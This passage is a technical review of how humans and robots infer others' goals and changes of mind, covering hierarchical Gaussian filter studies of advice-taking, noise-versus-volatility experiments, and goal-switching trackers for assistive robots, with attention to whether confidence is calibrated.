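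#### When the adviser settles down again

The 2026 study also looked at what happens after an adviser stops changing. He was steadily helpful for 34 trials, changed often over the next 102 (the volatile phase), and was steadily helpful again for the last 34. Brain responses to the results in the first phase differed from those in both later phases, which did not differ significantly from each other. Charlton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people still perceived the adviser as volatile after he had settled down. Practice or tiredness could also have made the later responses resemble each other.

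The model that best explained the participants' choices supports their interpretation to some extent. It is an HGF in which the log-volatility x₃ drifts back towards a personal baseline m:

$$x_3^{(k)} \sim N\left(x_3^{(k-1)} + 0.1\,(m - x_3^{(k-1)}),\; \vartheta\right)$$

On each trial, the expected volatility moves a tenth of the way towards the baseline m, so without new evidence it covers about half the distance in seven trials. The average fitted m was higher than the value the researchers had assumed beforehand, which suggests that people expected more volatility as the game went on. A person with a high baseline would keep expecting a reliable adviser to change, and could be underconfident about the adviser's intentions for a long time.

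This evidence has the same weakness as the 2014 study. Advice accuracy varied more in the volatile phase than in the steady ones, and Charlton and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effects may reflect learning about noise. Participants in their study and in the retest study came from the same larger project on early psychosis in Basel, so the two samples may overlap.

### An adviser who watches the player

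In the live game, the adviser had reasons for changing sides. He could see the player's score and had an incentive to start misleading once it reached 35. Whether he later went back to helping depended on whether the player had realized he was misleading them. A player who thought "he may turn on me once I'm doing well" could become cautious before the first misleading tip. The HGF includes none of this, so it can't reproduce that early caution.

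Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this kind of reasoning, but they give two reasons why the omission may matter less than it seems. First, people often don't reason far about each other. In an investment game they cite, about half of 195 investors didn't try to simulate their partner's play. Second, they say that nine of their 16 advisers had a fixed strategy and so were unlikely to have been reasoning about the player. But in their own results, seven advisers had a fixed strategy and nine changed sides in response to the score.

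Advisers adapt to the people they advise. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* reports four experiments in which two advisers competed for a client's attention. Advisers expressed the most confidence when they had recently done better than their rival but the client was listening to the rival. A client who took that confidence purely as a sign of good information would misjudge how reliable the advice was.

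The later studies of the lottery game avoided the problem by using recordings, which let researchers give many players the same advice. But a recorded adviser can't react to the player, so he can't wait until a particular player trusts him before he starts to mislead. The 2017 study used recordings of two advisers and the 2020 study used four, so there is much better evidence about how players differ than about how they respond to different kinds of adviser.

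## Experiments on how people misjudge noise and change

The adviser game did not show whether one player had mistaken noise for a change of mind or whether the fitted model had wrongly treated noise in his behavior as one. Tasks about shapes or hidden birds suit this question better because researchers can set the noise and volatility separately.

### When noise looks like change

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, tested 70 people on a task that varied both noise and volatility. On each trial, a participant chose between two shapes and then saw how a £1 win and a £1 loss were split between them. In a stable block, the average share stayed the same for 60 trials. In a volatile block, it jumped between a low range (25p to 40p) and a high one (60p to 75p) every 9 to 15 trials. The standard deviation of the noise was either 5p or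 35p. Outcomes therefore varied about as widely in a stable, high-noise block as in a volatile, low-noise one. Participants knew only that the better shape might change, so they had to use the order of the outcomes to tell noise from volatility.

An ideal Bayesian observer given the same outcomes as the participants learned faster under high volatility and more slowly under high noise. The participants also learned faster under high volatility, but noise had no consistent effect on how fast they learned. In the stable blocks, they learned significantly faster when noise was high, the opposite of the ideal response.

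Pulcu and Browning then impaired the observer in several ways to see which version learned as people do. A version that couldn't adapt to changes in noise made a much larger error than people did, and one that couldn't adapt to changes in volatility learned more slowly in volatile blocks. The closest match was an observer that could distinguish only a few levels of noise and volatility. The versions that best matched people's choices distinguished fewer levels of noise than of volatility, and they tended to label noisy trials as volatile.

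The earlier cup example shows how coarse estimates can cause this error. Suppose the intended spot drifts with a variance of 0.5. The assistant can estimate volatility freely, but it can only represent the noise variance as 1 or 4. The last column shows the learning rate it settles on after a long series of placements.

| True noise variance | Right learning rate | Learning rate with coarse noise estimates |
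|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the true noise is 2, a noise estimate of 1 fits better than one of 4. The assistant attributes the remaining variation to volatility, raising its volatility estimate from 0.5 to about 1.3, so it learns faster when it should learn more slowly. When the noise is 4, its learning rate is right again. This fits earlier experiments, which Pulcu and Browning cite, in which people did learn more slowly when the noise was obvious.

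The coarse observer's match with people's learning rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pulcu and Browning chose each observer's coarseness to fit the same choices. They acknowledge this and used pupil size as a separate check. Pupils should be larger when people revise their beliefs more, as they should when volatility is high or noise is low. Pupil size didn't change with the actual volatility of the blocks and was larger when their actual noise was high, but it followed the expected pattern when compared with the coarse observer's estimates of volatility and noise. In a stricter test, they first removed the variation in pupil size that the ideal observer's estimates could explain. The coarse observer's noise estimate explained a little of the remaining variation (p = 0.04), but its volatility estimate did not (p = 0.75).

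Pulcu and Browning inferred participants' uncertainty from their choices, pupil data and a fitted model, rather than asking how confident they were. They call the behaviour rational because people responded correctly to the noise they thought was there. But misjudging the noise led to worse choices, and nothing about the stakes justified it, so the misjudgment was an error by the standards of the task.

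### Drifts and jumps

Noise may also speed up learning because of how people expect a quantity to change. Someone who expects it to drift should correct about the same share of every error, while someone who expects it to stay put and occasionally jump should mostly ignore small errors and start over after large ones.

Suppose an assistant is sure where a person has been putting down a cup. It allows a 5% chance that the person has jumped to a new spot, which could be anywhere along 40 cm of table. If it thinks the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the chance of a jump is 0.5% when the cup lands 1 cm from the usual spot and 91% when it lands 4 cm away. If it thinks the standard deviation is 2 cm, the chance of a jump at 4 cm is only 5%. An assistant that doesn't yet know how noisy the person is can therefore reasonably mistake noise for a jump. The averages in Pulcu and Browning's volatile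 blocks did jump, so some participants may have been reasoning this way.

People can adapt to either kind of change if the instructions describe it. When they know that a target sometimes jumps, they learn much faster from large errors than from moderate ones. When they know that it drifts, they treat errors of different sizes more alike. They can also separate noise from jumps when they choose how wide an area to cover, a fairly direct sign of confidence. They cover a wider area for as long as the noise is high, but only briefly after a jump.

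### Intact, noise-blind and volatility-blind learners

Fang and Piray found that people on average learn more slowly when noise is high. In their main task, 2,532 people recruited online moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements provided the volatility and the wind provided the noise. Each could be high or low, giving four blocks. Fang and Piray measured the learning rate as the share of each error that people corrected with the bucket, which required no model of their beliefs. Unlike Pulcu and Browning's participants, these people knew from the cover story that the bird and the wind were separate causes, which may explain the different result.

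The average hides large differences between people. Fang and Piray sorted participants into three groups, using cut-offs from an earlier sample of 643.

| Group | When volatility rises | When noise rises | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Learn faster | Learn more slowly | 526 |
| Noise-blind | Learn faster | Learn faster | 349 |
| Volatility-blind | Learn more slowly | Learn more slowly | 315 |

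The remaining 1,342 people, just over half, didn't meet the criteria for any group. Fang and Piray argue that the strict cut-offs keep measurement error from affecting which group people are put in. However, they classified each person from a single session, and many measures from the adviser game changed considerably when people played it again two weeks later. A second session would be needed to show whether people remain noise-blind over time.

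Participants also filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. The noise-blind group scored higher than the volatility-blind group on anxiety and depression, while the volatility-blind group scored higher on a factor that mainly reflected gambling, compulsive buying and problem gaming. Both differences were only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Across the whole sample, people's response to noise was unrelated to either kind of symptom. More anxious or depressed people learned faster in general, and the learning of people with more gambling-type symptoms sped up less when volatility rose.

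Those last two results also appeared in a second experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, where 723 people looked for treasure left by a sea lion and tried to avoid jellyfish stings. These people had also taken part in the first experiment, so the sample was not independent. The link between anxiety or depression and fast learning was stronger in the jellyfish task. Reacting to a chance sting in this game gave no protection against the next one, though reacting quickly to losses may make sense when missing a warning could lead to serious harm.

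Neither experiment measured confidence. The bucket task measured how far people revised their estimates, and in the yes-or-no tasks even the learning rates were inferred from a fitted model. Misreading noise or volatility made people's predictions less accurate, so blindness to either counts as an error here.

### Less certain about people who behave badly

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, asked people directly how certain they were. Participants predicted 50 choices by each of two agents, who could earn money by giving someone in another room painful electric shocks. The "bad" agent would give an extra shock for about 43p, while the "good" agent required about £2.40. A computer model generated both agents' choices. After every third prediction, participants rated the agent from nasty to nice and rated their uncertainty from 0 to 100.

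The researchers balanced the choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn almost identically about the two agents, but people were less certain about the bad one. The researchers also fitted a simplified HGF to the predictions, with a separate ω for each agent. A participant with a higher ω allows for more drift in the agent's character and so changes their belief faster. The table shows the difference in ω as extra drift variance.

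| Study | People | Mean uncertainty, bad agent | Mean uncertainty, good agent | Extra drift variance for the bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in the laboratory | 38 | 28.6 | 20.6 | 54% |
| 2, online | 163 | 33.1 | 24.1 | 59% |
| 4, morality condition | 109 | 29.3 | 24.2 | 38% |
| 5, morality and skill | 189 | 27.9 | 24.2 | 37% |

The third study, with 135 people, made the agents' choices more random. It found the same pattern, with 66% more drift variance for the bad agent. The result also held for another 116 people who used a rating scale from bad to good instead of from nasty to nice. But the online studies excluded anyone whose predictions were worse than chance. This removed about a third of the recruits in Study 2, so the results may not apply to people who find such judgements hard.

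The study with added noise is weaker evidence about whether people recognise noise. If participants had recognised it, they should have learned more slowly, and the fitted ω should have been lower because the model has no separate setting for noise. It was only slightly lower than in Study 2, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The size of the expected difference depends on how much randomness the researchers added.

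If a model can't learn the noise level, fitting it to someone who believes noise is low may wrongly suggest that they believe character is changing. The uncertainty ratings make that less likely here, because anyone who thought the bad agent's choices were unusually free of noise should have felt more certain about that agent. But someone with a middling opinion of an agent may report uncertainty because neither "nasty" nor "nice" fits, even if they can predict the agent's choices well. In Study 1, participants ended up rating the bad agent 43 on the 100-point scale, close to the middle, and the good agent 79.

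#### Surprise, threat and skill

Two findings count against the explanation that the bad agent surprised people because they expect others to behave well. When Siegel and colleagues asked 30 other people how most people would choose, their average expectation was slightly closer to the bad agent than to the good one. In her doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms of Moral Inference*, Siegel also manipulated people's expectations beforehand and found that the asymmetry remained.

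Siegel and colleagues suggest that the bad agent seems threatening, and that threat makes beliefs less certain. In Study 4, a separate group predicted how well two basketball players would score and was about equally certain about the skilled and the unskilled player. In Study 5, participants learned about the morality and the basketball skill of the same two agents, who were equally good players. They were slightly less certain about the bad agent's skill as well (uncertainty of 28.9 compared with 27.3), and their beliefs about it changed faster.

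In Study 6, 364 participants learned about either a bad agent or a good one, who then began to act more or less morally. They revised their ratings by an average of 19 points for bad agents and 15 for good ones, and the gap was wider when behaviour improved. Siegel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about bad people makes it easier to forgive them. But a good agent rated about 80 can gain only 20 more points, so the limit of the scale may explain part of the difference. People also revised their ratings nearly twice as far when behaviour worsened (22 points) as when it improved (11 points).

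#### Is the extra uncertainty sensible?

Siegel and colleagues regard the asymmetry as adaptive. Wrongly deciding that someone is bad can end a useful relationship, and a belief that changes easily lets the observer correct the mistake. This is a plausible reason for the tendency, but in this task both agents' choices were equally informative, so the extra uncertainty did not reflect weaker evidence.

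High stakes can justify paying closer attention or acting more cautiously without changing the probabilities. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a person wants target A, and moving towards the wrong target would do 20 times as much harm as moving towards the right one would do good. It should move only if it is more than 95% sure, so it should wait while still reporting 90%. Lowering its stated confidence would make it poorly calibrated. By that standard, people's lower certainty about the bad agent's basketball skill looks like an error, even if caution towards that agent is sensible.

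### Wagers that follow stability

Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, measured confidence with the betting version of the adviser game, in which 86 people learned about both the cards and the advice. Players bet more when either the card odds or the advice was stable. They were also more accurate when the advice was stable, but not when the card odds were. They may therefore have become more confident when the card odds stabilized without becoming more accurate. That would be a calibration error, but the study didn't test for it, and a bet also reflects how much someone minds losing.

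The researchers also fitted a three-level HGF. The coupling κ between estimated volatility and learning was weaker for the advice (0.46) than for the cards (0.62), and weaker still for the advice in people with more antisocial traits. They say this model fitted slightly better than a two-level version that doesn't track volatility, but both fit scores they report slightly favour the two-level version, so the differences in κ are weaker evidence than the bets.

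### An adviser who seems more and more changeable

Psychosis can lead people to believe, without good reason, that others intend to harm them. In *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*, Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues (2024) compared 18 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 19 people at high risk of developing it and 19 healthy controls. All played the adviser game with recorded advice that was steadily helpful at first and then changeable. Between the two phases, controls adjusted how often they followed the advice more than the patients or the high-risk group did.

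Hauke and colleagues wanted a model in which a person's view of the adviser could shift during the session. In the standard HGF, a higher starting estimate of volatility can represent suspicion, but it mainly affects the early trials. They therefore used the mean-reverting HGF described earlier, in which estimated log-volatility drifts towards a personal baseline m.

The adviser seems more and more changeable if m is above the starting value, and more and more stable if it is below. If κ = 0.5 and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards m on each trial, as before, setting m one unit above the starting value raises the expected drift variance by 38% after ten trials without new evidence and by 65% in the long run. The researchers expected a high m in early psychosis, when people seem to give too much weight to surprises, and a low m in people with firmly held delusions, who might explain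 surprises away.

The standard HGF best explained the controls' choices, and the mean-reverting version best explained the patients'. Results for the high-risk group were mixed. Patients had a higher m than controls, as expected, and people with a higher m reported paranoid thoughts more often. But neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of parameters or correlations they had tested. They found no sign of the low m they had expected with firm delusions.

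The study inferred perceived volatility entirely from choices, and its model makes choices more random as estimated volatility rises. A patient who became less consistent as the game went on could look like someone who saw the adviser as increasingly changeable. Fatigue could have made choices less consistent in the changeable phase, which always came second. The patients were also about twelve years older than the controls on average, and most were taking antipsychotic medication.

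The adviser did become more changeable, so expecting more change wasn't a mistake in itself. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with a high m adapted faster when advice switched between very helpful and very misleading, but random tips afterwards misled it more easily. Hauke and colleagues suggest that unstable circumstances, such as migration or a pandemic, may also lead people to perceive more volatility. Such an expectation could suit a person's life but be wrong for the game.

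### What a machine would copy from people

A designer might train a machine to reproduce people's judgements of one another, or set the constants of its HGF to values fitted to human choices. Either approach can copy human errors along with human skill. For example, suppose an assistant had the coarse noise estimates from the cup example and worked with someone with a moderately unsteady hand, whose noise variance was 2. Its 90% range for the intended spot would contain that spot only 81% of the time. The assistant would be overconfident and would treat the person's slips as changes of mind.

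Averaging over many people would not reliably remove such errors. In the bird task, the errors of noise-blind and volatility-blind learners partly cancelled out, so the average looked sensible. But most of Siegel and colleagues' participants could share the same bias about bad people, and averaging would preserve it. A machine that copied this bias might be less sure of a rude user's intended target than of a polite user's, although rudeness is not evidence about how someone steers.

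A model of human learning that includes people's errors is still useful for predicting how they will judge an assistive machine. A user who doesn't account for noise may take one clumsy movement as a sign that the machine has switched targets, and may start steering against it. The machine can predict that reaction and explain that the movement was a mistake, while using a more accurate model to infer what the user wants.

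## Tests of machines that follow a change of goal

People can adapt to sudden jumps in a target if they know to expect them. A machine can do the same if its model allows for the person switching from one goal on the list to another at any step. In the hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF), the hidden quantities drift instead of making such jumps.

### The two-goal example with a chance of switching

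In the ten-step example, the agent assumed that the person's goal never changed. Now suppose the agent uses the switching model used earlier for the adviser, with a 5% chance before each step that the person switches between A and B. Each step still has a 20% chance of being a slip that doesn't fit the current goal.

The chance of switching limits the agent's confidence. Even if it were certain of A, it would have to give B a 5% chance before the next step, so the odds for A before a step can't exceed 19 to 1. During a long run of steps towards A, these odds settle at about 14 to 1. Each step then multiplies them by four, so the agent's belief in A levels off at 98.3% after each step. It reaches 97.9% after four steps.

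When the person turns towards B, the belief in A falls to 78% after one step and 43% after two. The fixed-goal agent needed ten steps to get back to even odds. The table shows how the assumed chance of switching affects the result after a long run towards A.

| Assumed chance of switching per step | Highest belief in A | After 1 step towards B | After 2 | Steps until the agent favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
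| 0.5% | 99.8% | 97% | 89% | 4 |
| 5% | 98.3% | 78% | 43% | 2 |
| 20% | 92.5% | 44% | 18% | 1 |

This speed has drawbacks when the person never switches. The agent's confidence never rises above 98.3%, however long the person heads for A, and slips easily mislead it. Someone who always wants A still steps towards B one time in five. After two such steps in a row, which happen about once every 30 steps, the agent wrongly favours B. Even at its most confident, the agent puts the chance that the person will want A at the next step at only 93.5%, so an assistant that required 95% before starting a movement would never help.

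If the person switches 5% of the time, these beliefs are calibrated. After a long run towards A, a single step towards B is a slip in 78% of cases. But anyone who tests the agent only just after a switch will find it overconfident, because it can't detect the switch until the person acts on it. A fair test at those moments compares the agent with an ideal one that has the right model. Researchers can also group moments by something the agent could see, such as the first step that contradicts its belief.

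### Learning the goal and β together

The example assumes that the agent knows how reliably steps fit the goal. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025), the machine learns this too, by estimating the rationality coefficient β (α in the original). In the paper's Boltzmann model, the probability of a step is proportional to e^(−β × detour), where the detour is the extra distance the step adds to the shortest route to the goal.

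The algorithm keeps a probability for each goal and a separate distribution over β for each goal. At every observation, it:

1. shifts some probability between goals according to a fixed table of switching probabilities, and carries the beliefs about β along with it;
2. works out how probable the observed step was under each goal, averaging over β;
3. updates the goal probabilities and the β distributions by Bayes' rule.

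The beliefs about β move with the probability, so the machine doesn't have to relearn how directly someone walks each time they change goal. To forecast movement, it simulates up to 500 paths and divides them among the goals according to each goal's probability.

Yin and colleagues compared four versions in 500 random simulated trials. As before, a lower log score is better.

| Version | Mean probability on the true goal | Accuracy of predicted position | Log score for position |
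|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 | 0.33 | 10.74 |
| Fixed goal, learned β | 0.16 | 0.34 | 8.72 |
| Switching goal, fixed β | 0.31 | 0.55 | 3.85 |
| Switching goal, learned β | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3.62 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to switch. Learning β without switching improved the log score but did not help identify the goal. This is probably because a fixed-goal model has to treat a turn as erratic movement. It then lowers β and spreads its forecasts more widely, which makes them less badly wrong. Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal model also needed a lower β to account for a detour.

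When the goal could switch, learning β slightly raised the probability on the true goal (p = 0.04), but the difference in log score was not statistically significant. Learning β did make the belief steadier. In one case, the true β was 20 but the fixed versions assumed 80, so they treated every small deviation as strong evidence. The switching version with fixed β swung between goals from one step to the next, while the version that learned β stayed stable.

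The log score in these trials measures how well the machine forecasts position. Those forecasts can be good even when the machine has inferred the wrong goal, for instance if two goals lie in the same direction, so the score doesn't test whether the machine's confidence in a goal is calibrated.

Yin and colleagues also assumed the switching probabilities, setting in advance a high chance of keeping the current goal and equal chances of moving to each of the others. Their printed formula for the probability of keeping the goal, 1 − 1/(0.0025N) with N goals, gives a negative number for any list of fewer than 400 goals. They tested lists of 50 to 150, so the formula is presumably a misprint and the rate they used is unclear. Because the rate was fixed in advance, the machine learns how erratic a person is but not how often they change goals.

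#### Pedestrians, a drone and a robot dog

Yin and colleagues also forecast the paths of real pedestrians in five recorded scenes, 4.8 seconds ahead. Their Bayesian method had an average error of 0.34 to 0.46 metres. Three neural-network methods had average errors of 0.54 to 1.47 metres over 20 attempts, although their best attempt was often closer than the Bayesian forecast. The Bayesian method's error also varied much less between repeated runs, but this doesn't show that it was well calibrated, since a forecaster can repeat the same overconfident prediction every time. The recordings don't include the pedestrians' intentions, so they can't show whether the inferred goals were right.

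In eight further runs, four with a drone and four with a four-legged robot, a human operator changed the robot's goal several times on the way. The algorithm detected the changes quickly in the examples shown, and each update took an average of 1.83 milliseconds. Yin and colleagues do not report how often it identified the right goal overall in these runs.

### Deciding which past actions still count

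A switching filter discounts all old evidence at the same rate, which wastes information when goals share steps. Someone who chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs the vegetables. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that estimates which earlier actions are still relevant.

The robot tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions. If at least one subset fits a known recipe, it assumes that the person hasn't changed their mind. If none fits, it infers a change and looks for new subsets, starting by dropping the actions that appear in the fewest recipes. To identify the new goal sooner, it also does the steps that many of the remaining recipes share, leaving the person to do the steps that differ between recipes.

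Ghose and colleagues tested the robot on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with simulated cooks who either kept to one recipe or switched once. Some of the cooks who switched also made mistakes on 10% of their actions. When cooks switched, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than three other methods and needed fewer extra steps. One of the three was a recursive Bayesian filter that allows goals to change. When cooks kept to one recipe, this filter and the robot both settled roughly halfway through.

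The new robot differs from the Bayesian filter both in how it tracks goals and in how it chooses actions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. The robot could have done better mainly because it prompted cooks to reveal their goals.

The robot's test for a change is also all or nothing, so it can't tell a slip that fits no recipe from a change of mind. The average session had 28.7 steps, and the cook took about half of them, so a cook with a 10% mistake rate slips about 1.4 times per session and switches at most once. Ghose and colleagues don't report how often the robot mistook a slip for a switch. A cook making an unlisted recipe would also seem to keep changing their mind.

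In a demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, whereas the Bayesian filter had difficulty until the final step. For this comparison, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right recipe was among the top three.

### Checking a confident reading before acting on it

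In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested goal tracking with ten people who assembled electrical connectors alongside a robot arm. Each person lined up the parts at four places on a table, and the arm pushed them together. If a push failed, the person could guide the arm by hand.

The robot tracks intentions at two levels. The lower level is the place the person's hand is heading for, and the upper level is whether they are working alone or want to guide the arm. The tracker updates 30 times a second and assumes a 99% chance at each update that an intention stays the same. Under the model, an intention therefore lasts 3.3 seconds on average and has a 55% chance of lasting at least two seconds. The designers set this rate in advance, as in Yin and colleagues' algorithm.

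An early version of the tracker changed its belief too sharply with each new hand position, so Huang and colleagues altered the likelihood to make the tracker react less. This amounts to manually lowering the precision of the evidence. They also made the robot wait before acting. For example, it approaches a person to offer guidance only after the probability that the person wants guidance has stayed above 0.9 for half a second.

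One version of the robot also keeps checking this reading during the approach. If the person's hand heads elsewhere, the arm withdraws. In trials where the robot had misread someone, people used an average of 9 joules to move the arm with this version, compared with 20 joules without the check. They also rated how well it recognized the way they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.7. Checking an inference while acting on it can therefore reduce the consequences of an error even if the stated confidence is too high.

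#### How often the confident readings were wrong

Huang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how many readings were false. Trials averaged 1.61 successful recoveries by hand and 0.58 false readings without the check, and 1.74 and 0.86 with it. If each recovery followed one correct reading, 26% of the readings were false without the check and 33% with it. A calibrated tracker would be wrong less than 10% of the time when it gave a probability above 0.9.

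Some of these readings may have been right when the robot made them. In one case, a participant thought a push had failed and reached for the arm, then saw that the push had worked and pulled back. Huang and colleagues count this as a false reading, although the participant did change their mind.

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and colleagues (2026) report confident errors more directly in *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information*, as a side result of testing a monitor for stalled information gathering. One monitored system was a Bayesian estimator of where a remote robot's operator wanted to go. In 20 trials with three goals each, the estimator favoured the wrong goal at the start of all 60 stretches (one per goal), and in 42 of them it gave that goal a probability above 70%. The average probability on the true goal rose from 14% at the start of a stretch to 97% at the end.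 In trials with two goals each, the estimator was confidently wrong at the start of only 4 of 40 stretches.

These figures show that the estimator recovers, but they don't test its calibration. Even an ideal filter makes confident errors when it is tested at moments chosen because the goal has just changed. Slowness to detect a change can't be the only cause of the errors, because 20 of the 60 stretches came at the beginning of a trial, when no earlier goal could have biased the estimate. Panagopoulos and colleagues don't say whether the operators were real people.

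### Switches that depend on what has happened

With a fixed switching rate, a change of goal is equally likely at every step. In reality, the causes of a change often build up over time, as when someone gives up after repeated failures. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), developed a method that learns such patterns from recordings. It uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the sequence so far, to give each of K intentions a weight f at every step. PRISM combines this weight with the probability π of the observed action under that intention:

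$$P(\text{intention } k) = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})}$$

The probabilities π come from a Boltzmann model with a separate set of preferences for each intention. PRISM learns the preferences along with the switching pattern, so the designer only has to choose the number of intentions.

In the first test, a simulated agent tried to reach one corner of a grid. Each time it hit a barrier, the chance that it would give up and head for the opposite corner rose by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM's estimate of the agent's intention followed this hidden build-up and switched sharply after repeated hits. PRISM fitted new sequences better than a model with a constant switching rate. It also had the smallest error in recovering the agent's preferences after it gave up, but a single-intention model had a smaller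 error for the original goal (2.06 compared with 2.40). This contradicts the claim by Sheng and colleagues that PRISM recovered both sets of preferences most accurately.

The second test used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze. PRISM found three intentions, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. It typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52% (an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per move), compared with 48% (−0.73) for a method that uses only a fixed number of past locations.

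However, these are not forecasts in the usual sense because, as Sheng and colleagues describe the network, its input at each step includes the action that the model then has to explain. The network can therefore favour an intention that suits that action. An assistant predicting what someone will do next would not have this advantage.

In the third test, PRISM divided recordings of people operating robot arms into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The recordings had no labels for the operators' intentions, so the researchers judged the divisions by whether they made sense. These are stages of one plan rather than changes of mind, and learned switching could be most useful for telling the two apart. An agent with a fixed rate of switching treats someone who carries boxes back and forth as repeatedly changing their mind, but a network that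 remembers the last ten steps could learn when the next turn is due.

PRISM works on complete recordings and can't yet track a person live. Sheng and colleagues tried a version with explicit switching probabilities, which would make live tracking possible. This version fitted the data about as well as the original, but the preferences it recovered were harder to interpret.

### What the tests scored

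None of these studies measured whether confidence in a goal was calibrated.

| Study | Whose goals changed | Switching rate | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Simulated walkers, recorded pedestrians, robots with a human operator | Set in advance | Probability on the true goal, forecasts of position |
| Ghose and colleagues | Simulated cooks, one researcher | None; a rule detects changes | Correct guesses, extra steps |
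| Huang and colleagues | Ten real people | Set in advance | Time, effort, ratings; tracking accuracy in one trial |
| Sheng and colleagues | A simulated agent, mice, people operating robot arms | Learned from recordings | Fit to actions, recovered preferences |
| Panagopoulos and colleagues | Robot operators, real or simulated | Not stated | Confident errors at the start of each goal |

The average probability of 0.34 that Yin and colleagues' full version gave to the true goal comes closest to measuring calibration, but very different forecasters could get the same figure. A forecaster that gave the true goal 34% every time would average 0.34, and so would an extremely overconfident one that was completely certain every time but right in only 34% of cases. A reliability diagram would distinguish them, and the researchers could draw one from their existing simulated trials because they know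 the true goal at every step.

### Drift, jumps and learned rates

Drift models suit gradual changes, such as an adviser slowly losing interest in helping. A model with only the states "helps" and "misleads" can't represent an adviser halfway between them. It classes his decline as occasional slips, then switches abruptly to "misleads". But when someone drops one target for another, a jump model can soon assign the new goal a high probability, whereas a drift model continues to predict large movements. In the two-goal example, six steps towards B raise the probability of B to 98%. Sheng and colleagues cite evidence that mice alternate between distinct strategies, which favours jump models for at least some behaviour.

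A fixed switching rate works well only for people who change their minds about that often. Learning the rate for each person would help, but a short session gives little evidence about it. A cooking session lasts about 29 steps, and one change in that time is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 18% per step. According to the earlier table, an agent with a rate at the low end of this range would need more than four contrary steps to change its mind, while one near the high end would need only one or two. An assistant would therefore have to start with a rate learned from other users and adjust it slowly.

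A learned switching rate can also be wrong if the person changes goals more often at some times than at others. Suppose a cook considers several recipes, switching before 20% of steps, and then settles on one and switches before only 0.5%. An agent that assumes 5% throughout would be too slow to notice changes at first and too quick to mistake slips for changes later. None of the systems tested here has a volatility level like the top level of the HGF, which could raise the assumed rate after several changes close together and lower it as the cook settles down.

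Such a level would be useful only if changeable periods last long enough for the agent to recognise them. In the adviser example, the HGF's top level learned almost nothing from six misleading tips. Such a level would also miss the first change in each period, because it responds only after changes begin. A model that learns what leads up to a change, as PRISM does, could anticipate the first change if its cause is visible in the person's earlier behaviour.

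## Tests of machines that lower confidence when a person does not fit the model

The switching models in the previous section can follow a person from one goal to another only if both goals are on the list. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to handle an incomplete model of a person. The robot treats the rationality coefficient β as confidence in its own model, so when β falls, it makes less confident forecasts and leaves the person more room.

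### Learning β from each step

After each step the person takes, the robot updates its belief b about β by Bayes' rule, then mixes in a little of a uniform belief:

$$b'(\beta) \propto P(\text{step} \mid \beta, \text{goal})\,b(\beta), \qquad b_{\text{next}}(\beta) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,b'(\beta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

Here N is the number of values of β the robot considers, and ε is a small constant. About ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough in practice and kept the update fast. The second formula is the smoothing step, which reduces the weight of older evidence.

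Smoothing matters most after a long period of predictable behaviour. Suppose a robot considers only two values of β, a high one at which 98% of steps fit the person's goal and a low one at which half do. The person takes 100 fitting steps and then heads somewhere else. Without smoothing, the robot needs 21 contrary steps before it considers the low β more likely. With ε = 5%, its belief in the high β is only 95% before the first contrary step, and falls to 43% after one and 3% after two. If the person then behaves as predicted again, the belief passes 50% after four steps.

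The robot forecasts where the person will be by averaging over its belief about β. A high β gives a narrow forecast toward the goal, and a low β spreads the forecast in all directions. The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

That 1% limit applies to each moment separately. Fisac and colleagues use the highest probability at any one moment as the probability for the whole path, which they acknowledge is optimistic. A path with ten moments at 0.9% would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. They argue that constant replanning makes up for this, because the robot rarely has to finish a path that has become dangerous.

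### A quadcopter and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared the version that learned β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 (low confidence) and at 10 (high confidence).

When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the robot that learned β kept further away from them than the other two did and still reached its destination sooner. In the third test, people walked to two goals in the model and then to one that was missing from it. Learning β saved several seconds there but did not improve safety, because all three robots came about equally close to the person.

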